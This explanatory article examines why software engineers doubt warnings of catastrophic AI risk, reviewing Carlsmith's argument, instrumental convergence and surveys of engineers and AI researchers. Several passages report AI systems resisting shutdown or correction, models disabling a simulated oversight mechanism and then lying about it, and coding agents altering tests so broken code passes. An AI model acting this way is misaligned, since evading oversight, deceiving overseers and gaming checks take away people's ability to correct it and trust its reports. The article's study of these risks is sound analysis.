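# Why many software engineers doubt claims of catastrophic risk from AI

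## What the risk claims say, and what it means to doubt them

Catastrophic risk from AI is the chance that artificial intelligence causes harm on the scale of mass death or a lasting loss of human control. Existential risk is the narrower chance that AI ends humanity or permanently disempowers it. Some of the best-known AI scientists, and the heads of several companies that build AI, say that both risks are real. Software engineers often doubt these warnings, which seems odd at first because they know more about computers than most of the public does.

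The public warning usually cited is the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence published by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, on 30 May 2023. The signatories hold that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern neural networks, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which are "frontier companies", meaning companies that train the most capable models. The German broadcaster DW, in *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), noted that the preamble was more than twice as long as the statement. The statement gives no probability, date or account of how extinction would happen. This probably made it easier to sign, but it also means that rejecting the statement does not make clear which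 part of it someone doubts.

The dispute has since intensified. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces the warning. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reports that other AI researchers backed Coxon and that the Pentagon rejected the warning.

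### The steps of the argument

There are two main routes to disaster in the literature. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, separate AI systems that pursue goals at odds with human interests from accidents and deliberate misuse by people. The first route gets more of the attention. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, breaks it into six claims about the years up to 2070:

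1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at work that brings power (science, engineering, strategy, persuasion), that make and carry out plans, and that model accurately what power over people would achieve.
2. There are strong incentives to build and use such systems.
3. It is much harder to build systems of this kind that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that look attractive enough to deploy.
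4. Some deployed systems do seek power, and together they cause more than a trillion dollars of damage.
5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe.

Each claim assumes the ones before it, so a reader can assign a probability to each and multiply them. Carlsmith arrived at about 5 per cent in 2021 and raised the figure above 10 per cent the following year. Small differences in the individual probabilities can change the result a lot. Two people may both think each of the six claims more likely than not, but one who gives each an 80 per cent chance ends at about 26 per cent, while one who gives each 60 per cent ends just below 5 per cent.

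Newcomers often struggle with the third and fourth claims because it is not obvious why software would seek power or resist correction. A "goal" here can simply be an outcome that the system's behaviour steers towards, so the claims do not require the program to have feelings. Developers train a modern model rather than writing its goals line by line, and what it learns may differ from what they intended. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a small example in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

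A second idea, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls instrumental convergence, explains why a system might resist correction. Almost any final goal is easier to reach for a system that stays switched on, keeps its goal unchanged and has more resources. Swoboda and colleagues describe how people could then lose control. People notice that the system is doing something they did not want, and they try to shut it down or change its goal. The system works against them, and if it has become far more capable than they are by then, they cannot win control back. In many versions, the system becomes that capable by repeatedly improving its own design. Carlsmith puts less weight on this, so a critic who refutes runaway self-improvement has not refuted the six claims. Carlsmith puts more weight on a difference from ordinary accidents, which is that nuclear contamination is hard to clean up but does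 not try to spread, as an AI system might.

Researchers have observed some of this behaviour in the laboratory. In one study in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models instructed to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. The instruction strongly encouraged such behaviour, and the setting was artificial. In February 2026, the report concluded that systems showed early signs of the relevant abilities, but at levels too low for a real loss of control. That judgement will soon be out of date, since the report also estimated that the length of tasks AI agents can complete doubles about every seven months.

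The misuse route requires only that a person who wants to kill on a large scale gets useful help from an AI system, which need not have a wayward goal of its own. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which researchers repurposed an AI system designed to find medicines and obtained thousands of potential chemical weapons, some possibly deadlier than any known agent. A list of molecules is still a long way from a weapon, because someone has to make the substance and spread it. But the objection that "AI is only a tool" doesn't address this route. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, considers deliberately malicious AI the strongest argument against the doubters.

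Some cases fall between the two routes. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts extinction scenarios by who intends the killing: a state, an institution, an individual, the AI itself, or nobody. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) counts it as loss of control even when people passively hand control over and find no clear way to get it back.

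### Whose doubt

Software engineers are paid to design, write or run software, whether or not the work involves AI. Most of them work on software that has nothing to do with extinction, such as payroll systems, games and hospital records. Some build products on AI models, writing code that sends requests to a model another company trained, then checks and uses the answers. AI researchers, a much smaller group, work on the AI methods themselves. Frontier-company staff are all the people who work at a company like OpenAI or Anthropic, including lawyers and salespeople. The groups overlap. For example, Coxon, who spent three years at two frontier companies working on pretraining (the first and largest stage of training a model), belongs to the last two.

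A finding about one of these groups usually can't be generalised to "tech people". Engineers who build on a model see it fail on customers' requests. Researchers see how changes in training change a model's behaviour, and some staff at frontier companies see models that the public has not seen. The groups' incomes also depend on AI to very different degrees. And because people choose where to work, worried staff at a frontier company may have been worried before they joined.

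Even within AI the answers vary. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that safety researchers firmly rejected the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated, while industry staff leaned towards agreeing with it. The industry staff all had graduate training or at least a year of paid work in machine learning, so their answers do not represent the views of software engineers outside the field, such as someone who maintains a payroll system.

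### Five things to doubt

Yampolskiy's catalogue lists more than thirty objections. Most of them, along with common suspicions about AI companies, are based on doubt about one of five things.

The simplest doubt is that AI will not become capable enough to cause a catastrophe. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, call this outcome a "technical plateau". Those who expect a plateau argue that larger language models will not learn to plan, or that developers will run out of human-written data to train on. Cappelen and colleagues reply that superintelligence may not be necessary, since millions of roughly human-level systems in charge of weapons and large parts of the economy could be enough. They add that the technical obstacles matter more over the next few decades than over the next few thousand years, which does little to answer an engineer who is asking about the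 next few decades.

Someone can grant the capability and still doubt that harm would follow, perhaps because the systems' goals will be decent enough, or because people will catch and disable the bad ones. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) gives a careful version of this doubt. It accepts that AI systems will be misaligned to some degree, since even a system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would qualify. But the argument for catastrophe requires systems so indifferent to people that they would permanently disempower humanity to achieve their goals. Even if power would help a system achieve its goals, it does not follow that the system would go that far, just as money would help Thorstad with many goals, but it does not follow that Thorstad would rob a bank, even with no chance of getting caught.

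Thorstad also asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give every living human a tumour in order to cure cancer faster. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is weak evidence, because a model's answer in conversation may not match its behaviour when carrying out a task. The argument about the bank is stronger, but it leaves open whether catastrophe will happen. Thorstad concludes only that the leading arguments have not established that it will.

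Another kind of doubt is about probability. A person may think every step is possible but that the whole sequence is very unlikely. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) found only "weak plausibility" for such scenarios but still recommended continued monitoring.

So a low estimate does not settle whether the risk deserves priority, which is a fourth thing people can doubt. Swoboda and colleagues examine what they call the Distraction Argument, the view that talk of extinction draws attention away from misinformation, biased systems and lost privacy. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru is a prominent critic of this kind. Part of the argument is that talk of extinction increases hype and investment. Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence for this, and think a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT set off both the investment and the worry. Someone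 can also doubt that the risk deserves priority without making that claim, for example by accepting that the risk is sizeable but believing that nobody can do useful work on it yet.

The last doubt is about the speaker's sincerity. Coxon's thread included the line "This is not a marketing stunt", which only makes sense as a reply to people who think it is one. Whether executives mean what they say is a fair question, but answering it doesn't resolve the first four doubts, because executives could be right or wrong about the risk whether or not they are sincere.

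*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) used language models to analyse the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, a long-running interview show about technology, and find where optimists and pessimists first disagree. On existential risk, about 40 per cent of the root disagreements concerned what causes what, 26 per cent concerned forecasts, 19 per cent present facts and 11 per cent values. These results suggest that people argue over the doubts about capability, harm and probability more than the doubts about priority. However, the guests are well-known people arguing on air, and an engineer complaining to a colleague may have other things in mind.

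Suppose an engineer called Hanne maintains a ferry company's booking system. AI agents write most of her code, and she expects them to overtake her at the rest of her work, so she doesn't doubt that AI will be capable. She doubts that a system with strange goals could do much harm, because someone could always revoke its access or switch it off. She worries more about a small group using a model to design a pathogen. She puts the chance of catastrophe this century at 2 per cent. If the catastrophe killed everyone, that would be an expected 160 million deaths at today's population, which she thinks justifies a good deal of public spending. She also thinks that chief executives who warn of extinction while raising capital have a commercial motive, though she believes the researchers who resign. A pollster would count Hanne as a sceptic after asking for her probability of catastrophe, but not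 after asking whether governments should act.

### Explaining a belief and refuting it

One explanation for engineers' doubts is that years of building software have taught them how systems behave, and the claims of catastrophe do not match what they have learned. Another is that they distrust AI companies and discount what those companies say. A third is that they are defending their profession's authority to judge what software can do, which the sociologist Thomas Gieryn would call boundary-work. A fourth, which competes with the other three, is that the doubters do not know the arguments.

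Any of these explanations could be correct without AI being any safer or more dangerous. Yampolskiy, for instance, attributes some doubt to money, quoting Upton Sinclair on how hard it is to make a man understand something when his salary depends on his not understanding it. Even if that is true of a particular engineer, it would only explain why the engineer believes AI is safe, not show whether the belief is true. Philosophers use the term "genetic fallacy" for judging whether a belief is true by how someone came to hold it.

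The origin of a belief still affects whether other people should treat it as evidence. If a car's fuel gauge has stuck at "full", the driver should stop relying on it, but has no reason to conclude that the tank is empty. Similarly, if an engineer would have doubted the risk whatever the evidence, that doubt is not evidence of either safety or danger. The explanations for engineers' doubt differ in whether they also give a reason for it. Knowledge of how software behaves is a reason to doubt the risk if it applies to AI. Distrust of someone is a reason to discount their testimony, but not their arguments. The wish to protect a profession is not a reason to doubt the risk.

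The same goes for people who believe in the risk. Safety researchers' salaries depend on there being a risk to study. A frontier company may gain if investors think its product is powerful enough to end the world, and someone whose friends are all frightened may become frightened too. Even if every signatory of the 2023 statement had such a motive, a skeptic would still need to answer Carlsmith's six claims.

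## What surveys show about engineers and AI researchers

No one seems to have asked a representative sample of software engineers how likely they think an AI catastrophe is, or whether they worry about one. The idea that engineers are unusually doubtful probably comes from what some of them write online, and those engineers may not be typical. There is better survey data on AI researchers, but two of the largest surveys appear to conflict. The median researcher in one gave a 5 per cent chance of human extinction or something similarly bad, while only 3.4 per cent of those in the other named existential risk as their main worry about AI.

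It is hard to survey a representative sample of software engineers, partly because nobody keeps a full list of them. Pollsters can draw doctors' names at random from a medical register. Most countries don't license programmers, so pollsters recruit them through websites, newsletters and conferences, and hear from whoever chooses to answer.

### What engineers have told pollsters

In 2018, Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, included several questions about the future of AI in its annual Developer Survey. Nearly three-quarters of respondents were more excited about the possibilities than worried about the dangers, and about a fifth were more worried than excited. Respondents also chose the most dangerous thing about advanced AI from four options: algorithms making important decisions, AI surpassing human intelligence, shifting definitions of fairness, and the automation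 of jobs. Roughly a quarter chose AI surpassing human intelligence. That share is high for a profession with a reputation for dismissing the idea, but having only four options raises the share for each. The survey also took place more than four years before ChatGPT was released, so it is a poor guide to what engineers think now.

Later editions have asked much more about AI, mostly as a tool. Stack Overflow's *Getting ready for 2026 results* (2026) reviews the 2024 and 2025 answers. The share of developers using AI tools rose from 44 per cent in 2023 to 79 per cent in 2025. Between 2024 and 2025, the share with a favourable view of the tools fell from 72 to 60 per cent, and the share with an unfavourable view rose from 6 to 20 per cent. Among people still learning to program, 15 per cent were concerned about AI replacing jobs. None of the results in the review concerns catastrophe, and the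 fall in favourable views is not evidence that developers doubt the risk. A developer who has had a bad year with a coding assistant might conclude that such systems are too clumsy to threaten anyone, or that they are dangerous because companies will put them in charge of things despite their flaws.

The sample includes only people who visit the site and are willing to fill in a long questionnaire. Developers who now take their questions to a chatbot may never see the invitation, and their views about AI could easily differ from those of developers who still visit.

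A 2023 poll of AI engineers, broadly people who build products on AI models, comes closest to a direct answer. Amplify Partners, which invests in young technology companies, ran the poll, and Techopedia reported the result under the headline *AI Engineers Think There is a 40% Chance AI Kills Humanity*. If the average engineer in the poll really put the chance of doom at about 40 per cent, these engineers were far more worried than AI researchers, and the premise that engineers doubt the risk is wrong for at least this group.

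The average from Amplify's survey can't support a strong conclusion. Amplify asked for each respondent's "p(doom)", industry slang for the probability that AI ends in disaster, without defining doom or giving a date. One person may have been thinking of extinction by 2030 and another of a miserable economy in 2150. Techopedia's article omits the number of respondents and the method behind the average. It also reports that most AI engineers see "a less than zero probability" of AI destroying the world, presumably meaning more than zero, and this error makes the rest of its summary less reliable.

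The spread of answers is more useful than the average. Twelve per cent of respondents saw no chance of doom, and fewer than 1 per cent were certain of it. Most put the chance above 1 per cent, and most put it below 50 per cent. (If the average left out those who answered zero, the average for everyone would be about 35 per cent, so that uncertainty matters less than the missing definition.) At least in this poll, only a minority denied any risk, and most of the disagreement was over how large the chance is. That fits with Field's finding that industry staff leaned towards calling catastrophic risks overstated, since someone who puts the chance at 3 per cent can think that colleagues who say 40 per cent are overstating it.

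### The probability researchers give

In October 2023, AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, surveyed 2,778 people who had published in six leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the results. Different people received different versions of the question about extinction. The most general version, quoted in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), asked for the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent.

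The gap between the median of 5 per cent and the mean of 16.2 per cent shows how divided the respondents were. At least half of them thought the outcome unlikely, though often not negligible, and answered 5 per cent or less. For the mean to reach 16.2 per cent, the upper half of the answers must have averaged at least 27 per cent. Across the different forms of the question, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

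The survey question covered both human extinction and a permanent loss of power that people might survive, but newspapers reported that researchers saw a 5 per cent chance that AI could wipe out humanity. The 5 per cent figure was also the median of widely scattered answers, so it doesn't describe a shared view.

The wording also affected the answers. In another version of the question, Grace and colleagues asked about the same outcome, but only if it resulted from people's inability to control advanced AI. This narrower event cannot be more probable than the general one, yet the median estimate for it was 10 per cent, twice as high. Different people answered the two versions, so no individual was necessarily inconsistent. The most likely explanation is that naming a cause makes the disaster easier to picture. The result suggests that many respondents had no settled figure in mind and produced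 one when asked.

Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist and former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), declined to take part in the survey. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that he thought too many of the questions started from the standpoint of people already worried about existential risk. Some required respondents to assume that machines would eventually outperform humans at every task, which many AI researchers do not accept.

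Dietterich's complaint is fair for the questions that contained the assumption, but it has less force against the general extinction question, which did not. A researcher who expected AI progress to stall could have answered zero. But respondents can infer from being asked about extinction that somebody thinks the question worth asking, and a cautious scientist may be reluctant to answer zero for anything, so some of the 5 per cent answers may mean little more than "I can't rule it out".

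In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London argue that the survey treated AI researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, and that asking experts for a single number hides how unsure they are. They also point out that the organisation behind the survey focuses on existential risk. Grace and colleagues concede that they know of no unusual forecasting skill among their respondents. But they say they took significant steps to reduce bias, and they found that most groups of invited researchers responded at similar rates.

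A check of that kind can only compare respondents and non-respondents on known characteristics, such as where they work or how much they have published. It can't detect whether worried researchers were keener to reply. Suppose that researchers who see at least a 10 per cent chance of something as bad as extinction were twice as likely to respond as everyone else. Even with a bias that severe, their true share of the field would still be between about 23 and 34 per cent, instead of between 38 and 51.

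### What worries researchers most

To avoid forecasts, O'Donovan and colleagues asked an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They sent the survey to 99,516 people who had posted AI papers on the preprint server arXiv since 2020, and kept it open from 20 June to 22 July 2024. They reported a response rate of 7.6 per cent, which counts everyone who started the questionnaire. The final data cover 4,260 people, or 4.3 per cent of those invited. Three-quarters of them said their jobs mostly involved AI, and 77 per cent worked in universities or research organisations. They came from 92 countries, and a quarter were in the United States.

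In all, 3,718 people wrote an answer in the free-text box. The team sorted the answers by hand, giving each up to three of 51 codes. The most common concern was malicious use (10.6 per cent), followed by misuse, meaning incorrect or inappropriate use without criminal intent (9.9 per cent), misinformation (8.8 per cent) and the effect on jobs (7.1 per cent). About 126 people (3.4 per cent) mentioned existential risk. Another 1.4 per cent, including one who wrote "Nothing, it's just a software," had no worries.

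A low response rate makes the exact figure unreliable, but non-response is unlikely to have hidden a large number of people whose main worry was extinction. If such people had been half as likely to answer as their colleagues, the true share would be about 6.6 per cent.

The survey's respondents in firms, who are closer to engineering than those in universities, were more likely to name hype as their main worry, by 7 per cent to 4 per cent. They were also more likely to agree that the public worries too much about the risks of AI. Both results suggest more doubt in industry, which fits the claim that many engineers are doubtful. However, the difference on hype is only three percentage points, and the category covers any exaggerated claim, including promises about products. One answer in that category complained that people either overhype AI or treat it as an evil, "as if we lived in a sci-fi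 movie", but someone who worries about inflated sales pitches may have no opinion on extinction. The respondents in firms had also all written research papers, which most software engineers have not.

The researchers were much more positive about AI than the British public. O'Donovan and colleagues compared the researchers' answers with a 2023 survey by the Office for National Statistics, the British government's statistics agency. Among researchers, 87 per cent thought the benefits of AI outweighed or balanced the risks, against 57 per cent of the public. Nine per cent of researchers and 28 per cent of the public thought the risks were greater. But when the two groups picked harms from a list, both groups' top three were disinformation, the use of people's data without consent, and cybercrime. The comparison is rough because the researchers came from all over the world, although those working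 in Britain answered much like the rest.

A person may expect both great benefits and great risks from AI, so the 87 per cent figure does not necessarily mean that researchers see little danger. O'Donovan and colleagues describe a separate survey of 2,352 AI scientists in which the largest group, about 41 per cent, expected both, compared with about 21 per cent of the public.

### How both results can be true

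The UCL result has been used to argue against taking extinction seriously. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* says in its subtitle that the survey "suggests not". O'Donovan and colleagues likewise call the 3 per cent figure a corrective to the attention AI safety researchers give to speculative risks, and conclude that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology". That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the 5 per cent chance that the median researcher gave extinction only eight months earlier.

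AI Impacts asked researchers how likely an outcome was, while the UCL team asked which concern worried them most. The second question doesn't capture a researcher's other concerns. For example, a researcher might think AI is 90 per cent likely to flood elections with false stories and 5 per cent likely to end humanity. If they took "most worries you" to mean the harm they most expect, they would write "misinformation". If every AI researcher thought the same way, the UCL team would have found nobody whose main worry was existential risk, and AI Impacts would have found a median estimate of 5 per cent for that risk.

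Conversely, someone who gives extinction only a 1 per cent chance may count the expected deaths, as the ferry company's engineer Hanne did, and name extinction without hesitation. The share of people who name a risk therefore doesn't set a minimum or maximum for the probability they would give it.

If the two samples held the same opinions, at least 38 per cent of researchers would give a 10 per cent chance or more to an outcome as bad as extinction. Even if all of the 3.4 per cent who named existential risk belonged to that group, about nine in ten of its members would have named something else. This may be because people often worry most about what is already happening or what they could do something about, so they can believe there is a one in ten chance of extinction and still worry more about privacy.

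The number 3.4 also looks smaller than it is because the answers were scattered over so many codes. The right comparison is with the 10.6 per cent for the most common worry, not with 100 per cent. And the codes split up concerns that many people would count together. O’Donovan and colleagues had four other codes close to existential risk:

| Code | What the answers were about | Share of answers |
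|---|---|---|
| Alignment and control | Whether AI follows human values and stays under human control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | Catastrophic or irreversible harm from advanced AI | 3.4% |
| Advanced AI | The development of superintelligent or sentient systems | 2.0% |
| Safety | Unspecified fears that AI is unsafe | 1.6% |
| Disempowerment | People losing agency or meaning to automation | 1.0% |

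The shares for the five codes in the table add up to 12 per cent. The combined share can't be higher than that, but it could be lower, because one answer could carry up to three codes and so appear in several rows. It could be as low as 4 per cent, if everyone in the other rows was also in the largest one, but it is probably closer to 12. O'Donovan and colleagues report a combined figure of nearly 25 per cent for another cluster, made up of malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use. The four shares in that cluster add up to 26.8 per cent, so few answers carried more than one of its codes. With a similar overlap, the combined share for these five codes would be about 11 per cent.

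Eleven per cent would rival malicious use as the most common worry, but the comparison would be unfair because malicious use and misuse could be merged too. Not everyone in the table fears a catastrophe, either. The example answer O'Donovan and colleagues give for advanced AI only calls AGI "the most interesting one", and losing a sense of meaning to automation is sad but not a disaster on the scale of mass death. The sum shows that the ranking depends heavily on how the coders drew their categories, and that 3.4 per cent is a low estimate of how many researchers had something of this kind foremost in mind.

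The malicious-use code may also include people who worry about catastrophe, because it covers any intentional harm by criminals or members of the public, from fake voices on the telephone to engineered disease. The published shares don't separate these kinds of harm. If Hanne had been in the sample, her worry about pathogens would have put her in this category, and a reader of the results would have counted her among those with ordinary, near-term concerns. Others in the category do reject the idea of runaway AI. One of them wrote "I am not worried about super intelligent gone-rogue AI itself" and went on to blame the people who deploy much stupider systems for their own benefit.

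The UCL survey is good evidence that loss of control is not what most AI researchers think of first. Responsible AI UK similarly says the answers are valuable for showing how researchers currently perceive risk, not for predicting what will happen. But the survey is poor evidence that researchers are unconcerned about extinction, because respondents who named something else were never asked what they thought of it.

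### Where expectations about AGI come in

The UCL team asked whether AGI, meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work, is inevitable, but left respondents to define the term themselves. Fifty-one per cent agreed that it is, 24 per cent disagreed, and the rest did neither. About 5 per cent of those who agreed named existential risk as their main worry, compared with 1 per cent of those who disagreed. Hype was the main worry for 2 per cent of those who agreed and 10 per cent of those who disagreed.

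This is the clearest sign in either survey of where doubt comes from. Researchers who don't expect AGI hardly ever put extinction first, and are much more likely to worry that other people are exaggerating. Of the five kinds of doubt, theirs is mainly about capability. The correlation doesn't show which belief came first, and someone who finds talk of extinction silly may reject AGI because the two are discussed together. Even among those who thought AGI inevitable, about 95 per cent put some other worry first, and the group as a whole was more likely than the rest to want AI developed as quickly as possible.

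Other polls on capability can seem to contradict each other because they ask different questions. In a survey of 475 AAAI members, which O'Donovan and colleagues cite, 76 per cent thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. A researcher can hold that view and still think AGI is inevitable, because somebody may find a better approach. The AAAI question is more relevant for an engineer who wants to know whether to worry in the next ten years, but it matters less for Carlsmith's six claims, which run to 2070 and do not depend on any particular method.

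### Surveys since 2025

Both large surveys are now old for a subject that changes this fast. Tech Brew (2025) noted that the UCL fieldwork predated reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. More recent studies tend to show greater concern, but their samples are smaller or more selective and their questions, again, are different.

For *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers from frontier companies and universities in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The worry is that AI systems that improve AI could speed up progress until people lose track of it. That 80 per cent isn't comparable with UCL's 3.4 per cent, because the interviews were already about automating AI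 research, and participants could call it one of the most urgent risks without placing it above all the others. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the staff of frontier companies, but a sample of 25 can't establish a general difference between the two groups.

Estimates of catastrophic risk from AI depend heavily on how a catastrophe is defined. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 AI experts from several countries rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. This was a Delphi study, in which participants see a summary of the group's answers between rounds and can revise their own. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if the world carried on as usual. With practical precautions in place, five risks stayed above 10 per cent, including dangerous capabilities, weapons and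 cyberattacks, and the concentration of power.

These numbers are for a much lower bar than extinction, though they sound far more alarming than a 5 per cent chance of extinction with no deadline. An outcome could count as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people or cost more than 100 billion dollars, and a single bad hurricane can cost that much. An engineer who thinks a faulty software update might one day do 100 billion dollars of damage could agree with every one of the experts' estimates and still dismiss talk of extinction as nonsense.

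Who answers a survey matters as much as how its questions are worded. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes a survey of the audience at an event on AI risk at Harvard University, which used a question adapted from AI Impacts. Before the event began, the mean answer was 50.5 per cent, about three times the mean among AI researchers. People who choose to attend such an event are not a representative sample. The comparison with researchers is also inexact, because the organisers had changed the question slightly and offered ranges to choose from, and more than two years of AI progress had passed since the original survey. The figure was higher still in an internal poll at Conjecture, a British company focused on AI safety, where staff put the chance of extinction from advanced AI at 80 per cent, according to Techopedia. Surveys of engineers can be skewed in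 either direction for the same reason. A poll on a forum where people gather to complain about AI hype would probably find very little fear of extinction.

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November 2026 that more than half of the AI researchers in the most recent survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. In the summer of 2024, according to Tech Brew, four in ten of the UCL respondents opposed developing AI as quickly as possible and 29 per cent were in favour. Some researchers may well have changed their minds since then, but the two surveys don't measure the same opinion, because a person can oppose maximum speed without wanting anyone to slow down. The newer result also depends on whom the pollsters reached and what alternatives they offered. Nor does support for a slowdown reveal how likely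 a person thinks extinction is. A researcher might want a slowdown because of jobs, or because a few companies are gaining too much power, and still agree with the engineers who think AI will never kill everyone.

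## The reasons engineers give in online discussions

In online forums, engineers argue in their own words instead of answering a survey's questions, often after an AI company or a group of scientists issues a warning. However, no researcher seems to have published a count of the reasons software engineers give for doubting an AI catastrophe. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) note in *Method, Mind, and Morality* that large studies of how people talk about AI are still few. Their own study used newspaper articles, Twitter posts and 57 interviews with AI professionals. The closest studies of forums cover either developers' complaints about other things or discussions of AI among a general mix of people.

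### What researchers have counted

*An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (Baltes, Cheong and Treude, 2026) is the most careful study of developers' forums, and its subject is "AI slop", or low-quality material made with AI. In September 2025, the researchers searched for the phrase on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, and in three programming forums on Reddit. They collected 1,154 posts and sorted them using 15 codes, with more than one code allowed per post. An AI tool assigned the codes, and one of the researchers then checked every assignment and changed 234.

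Of the 978 posts the team categorized, 256 discussed the incentives behind slop, such as cost-cutting, and 227 discussed what the tools cannot do. So even when the subject was bad code, developers wrote about the people and companies behind it at least as often as about the technology. Some described failures that would also interest a safety researcher, such as AI agents changing tests so that broken code would pass. A developer may blame this on a stupid tool, while a safety researcher may see a system pursuing the wrong goal. The search phrase mostly finds posts by annoyed people, though, and the team dropped one thread because it was about using AI successfully.

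Engineers may also mean something different by "safety". When interviewers for *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025) asked developers for their views on "AI safety", the developers talked about false answers, privacy leaks, bias and unreliable software. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) collects the risks that developers report for AI models. Of these, 37 per cent concern safety, failures and limitations, and nearly all of that group are about weak capability or robustness. Developers who don't mention extinction in these settings may think the question is about something else.

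Studies of Reddit as a whole include many more people, but few of them can be identified as engineers. In *Excitements and Concerns in the Post-ChatGPT Era*, Qi, Pan and colleagues (2023) used software to group by topic 33,912 comments posted between the release of ChatGPT and 8 June 2023, just after the extinction statement. The largest topic was AI consciousness and intelligence, with 1,488 comments, and extinction was not among the ten largest. The researchers found opinion more polarised in "tech-centric" forums, but by far the biggest of these was r/singularity, which is for discussing runaway technological progress and is not aimed at working programmers.

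A later analysis, *What does Reddit actually talk about when it discusses AI*, sorted 6,374 posts from early 2026 into 23 groups. The most negative groups were about problems such as job losses, AI-generated spam and broken trust in particular AI companies, rather than extinction. Negative feeling is a poor measure of belief in catastrophe, though, as it was in Stack Overflow's surveys.

### Doubts about capability and mechanism

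Two discussion threads illustrate these reasons. *AI Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* drew 199 comments on Slashdot, a technology news site that many programmers read, in May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published its statement. Ryan5453's *Project Glasswing* (2026) is a Hacker News thread from 7 April 2026, when Anthropic restricted its Mythos model to selected organisations. Nolan (2026) reported that Anthropic considered the model too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for general release. The Hacker News examples below come mainly from 34 top-level comments posted in the first two hours.

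Many of the Slashdot commenters thought the chatbots of 2023 were too limited to be frightening. One called them "predictive typing keyboards on steroids". Another brought up a legal brief in which a chatbot had invented six court cases. A more technical commenter pointed out that a language model makes only a single pass through its network to produce each token (a word or part of a word), and saw no structural difference between these networks and those of fifty years earlier.

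The point about the single pass was accurate, but it doesn't show what such a system can or can't do, because the software runs the model repeatedly and feeds each token back in. The commenter, who titled the comment "Bad actors", also warned about people who would give a chatbot access to the internet and use it for scams and attacks on websites.

Commenters also drew opposite conclusions from AI's tendency to invent facts. The one who mentioned the legal brief thought it showed that AI wasn't much of a threat. Another agreed that ChatGPT makes things up all the time, but considered this the main danger, because people would get used to believing it and might one day ask it how to shut down a nuclear reactor.

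Other commenters accepted a very capable AI for the sake of argument and asked how it would kill anyone. "AI is far from being able to actually build factories," one wrote, adding that robots cannot repair themselves, so an AI that wiped out humanity would soon be gone too. Someone replied that this assumed a superintelligent AI would be stupid, and that a clever one would keep people around and manipulate them until it no longer needed them. The factory objection is therefore a good argument against a sudden massacre in the near future, but a weaker one against a gradual loss of control.

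One commenter made a similar argument about misuse, in reply to someone who imagined a doomsday cult making a "super corona" in a basement. The commenter said that such a cult isn't held back by a lack of knowledge that AI could supply, and that even skilled researchers couldn't make such a virus quickly or easily, with or without AI.

A third exchange was about where an AI's goals would come from. One commenter asked readers to imagine being an AI kept in a box by slow-thinking insects and wanting to get out. Another asked, "Why is your goal to escape the box?" The answer was that self-determination is part of being sentient. Instrumental convergence would have been a stronger reply, since it does not depend on sentience.

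One commenter on Hacker News argued that the industry already knows how to prevent security flaws through testing and standard good practice, but that companies are too lazy and cheap to do it. The commenter wanted a legal code for software, similar to building codes. The commenter accepted that serious harm could happen but denied that a powerful AI model is the right thing to focus on.

### Doubts about motive and standing

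Many commenters in both threads were suspicious of the companies. On Slashdot, one said an executive might insincerely warn of extinction to tell investors that the product is powerful, or to invite complicated regulation that small competitors cannot afford. Another said of the second reason, "This is 100% the motive". In the comments on TechSpot's *Experts and CEOs warn of extinction risk posed by AI*, someone compared the signatories to an arms industry warning that its guns might kill people.

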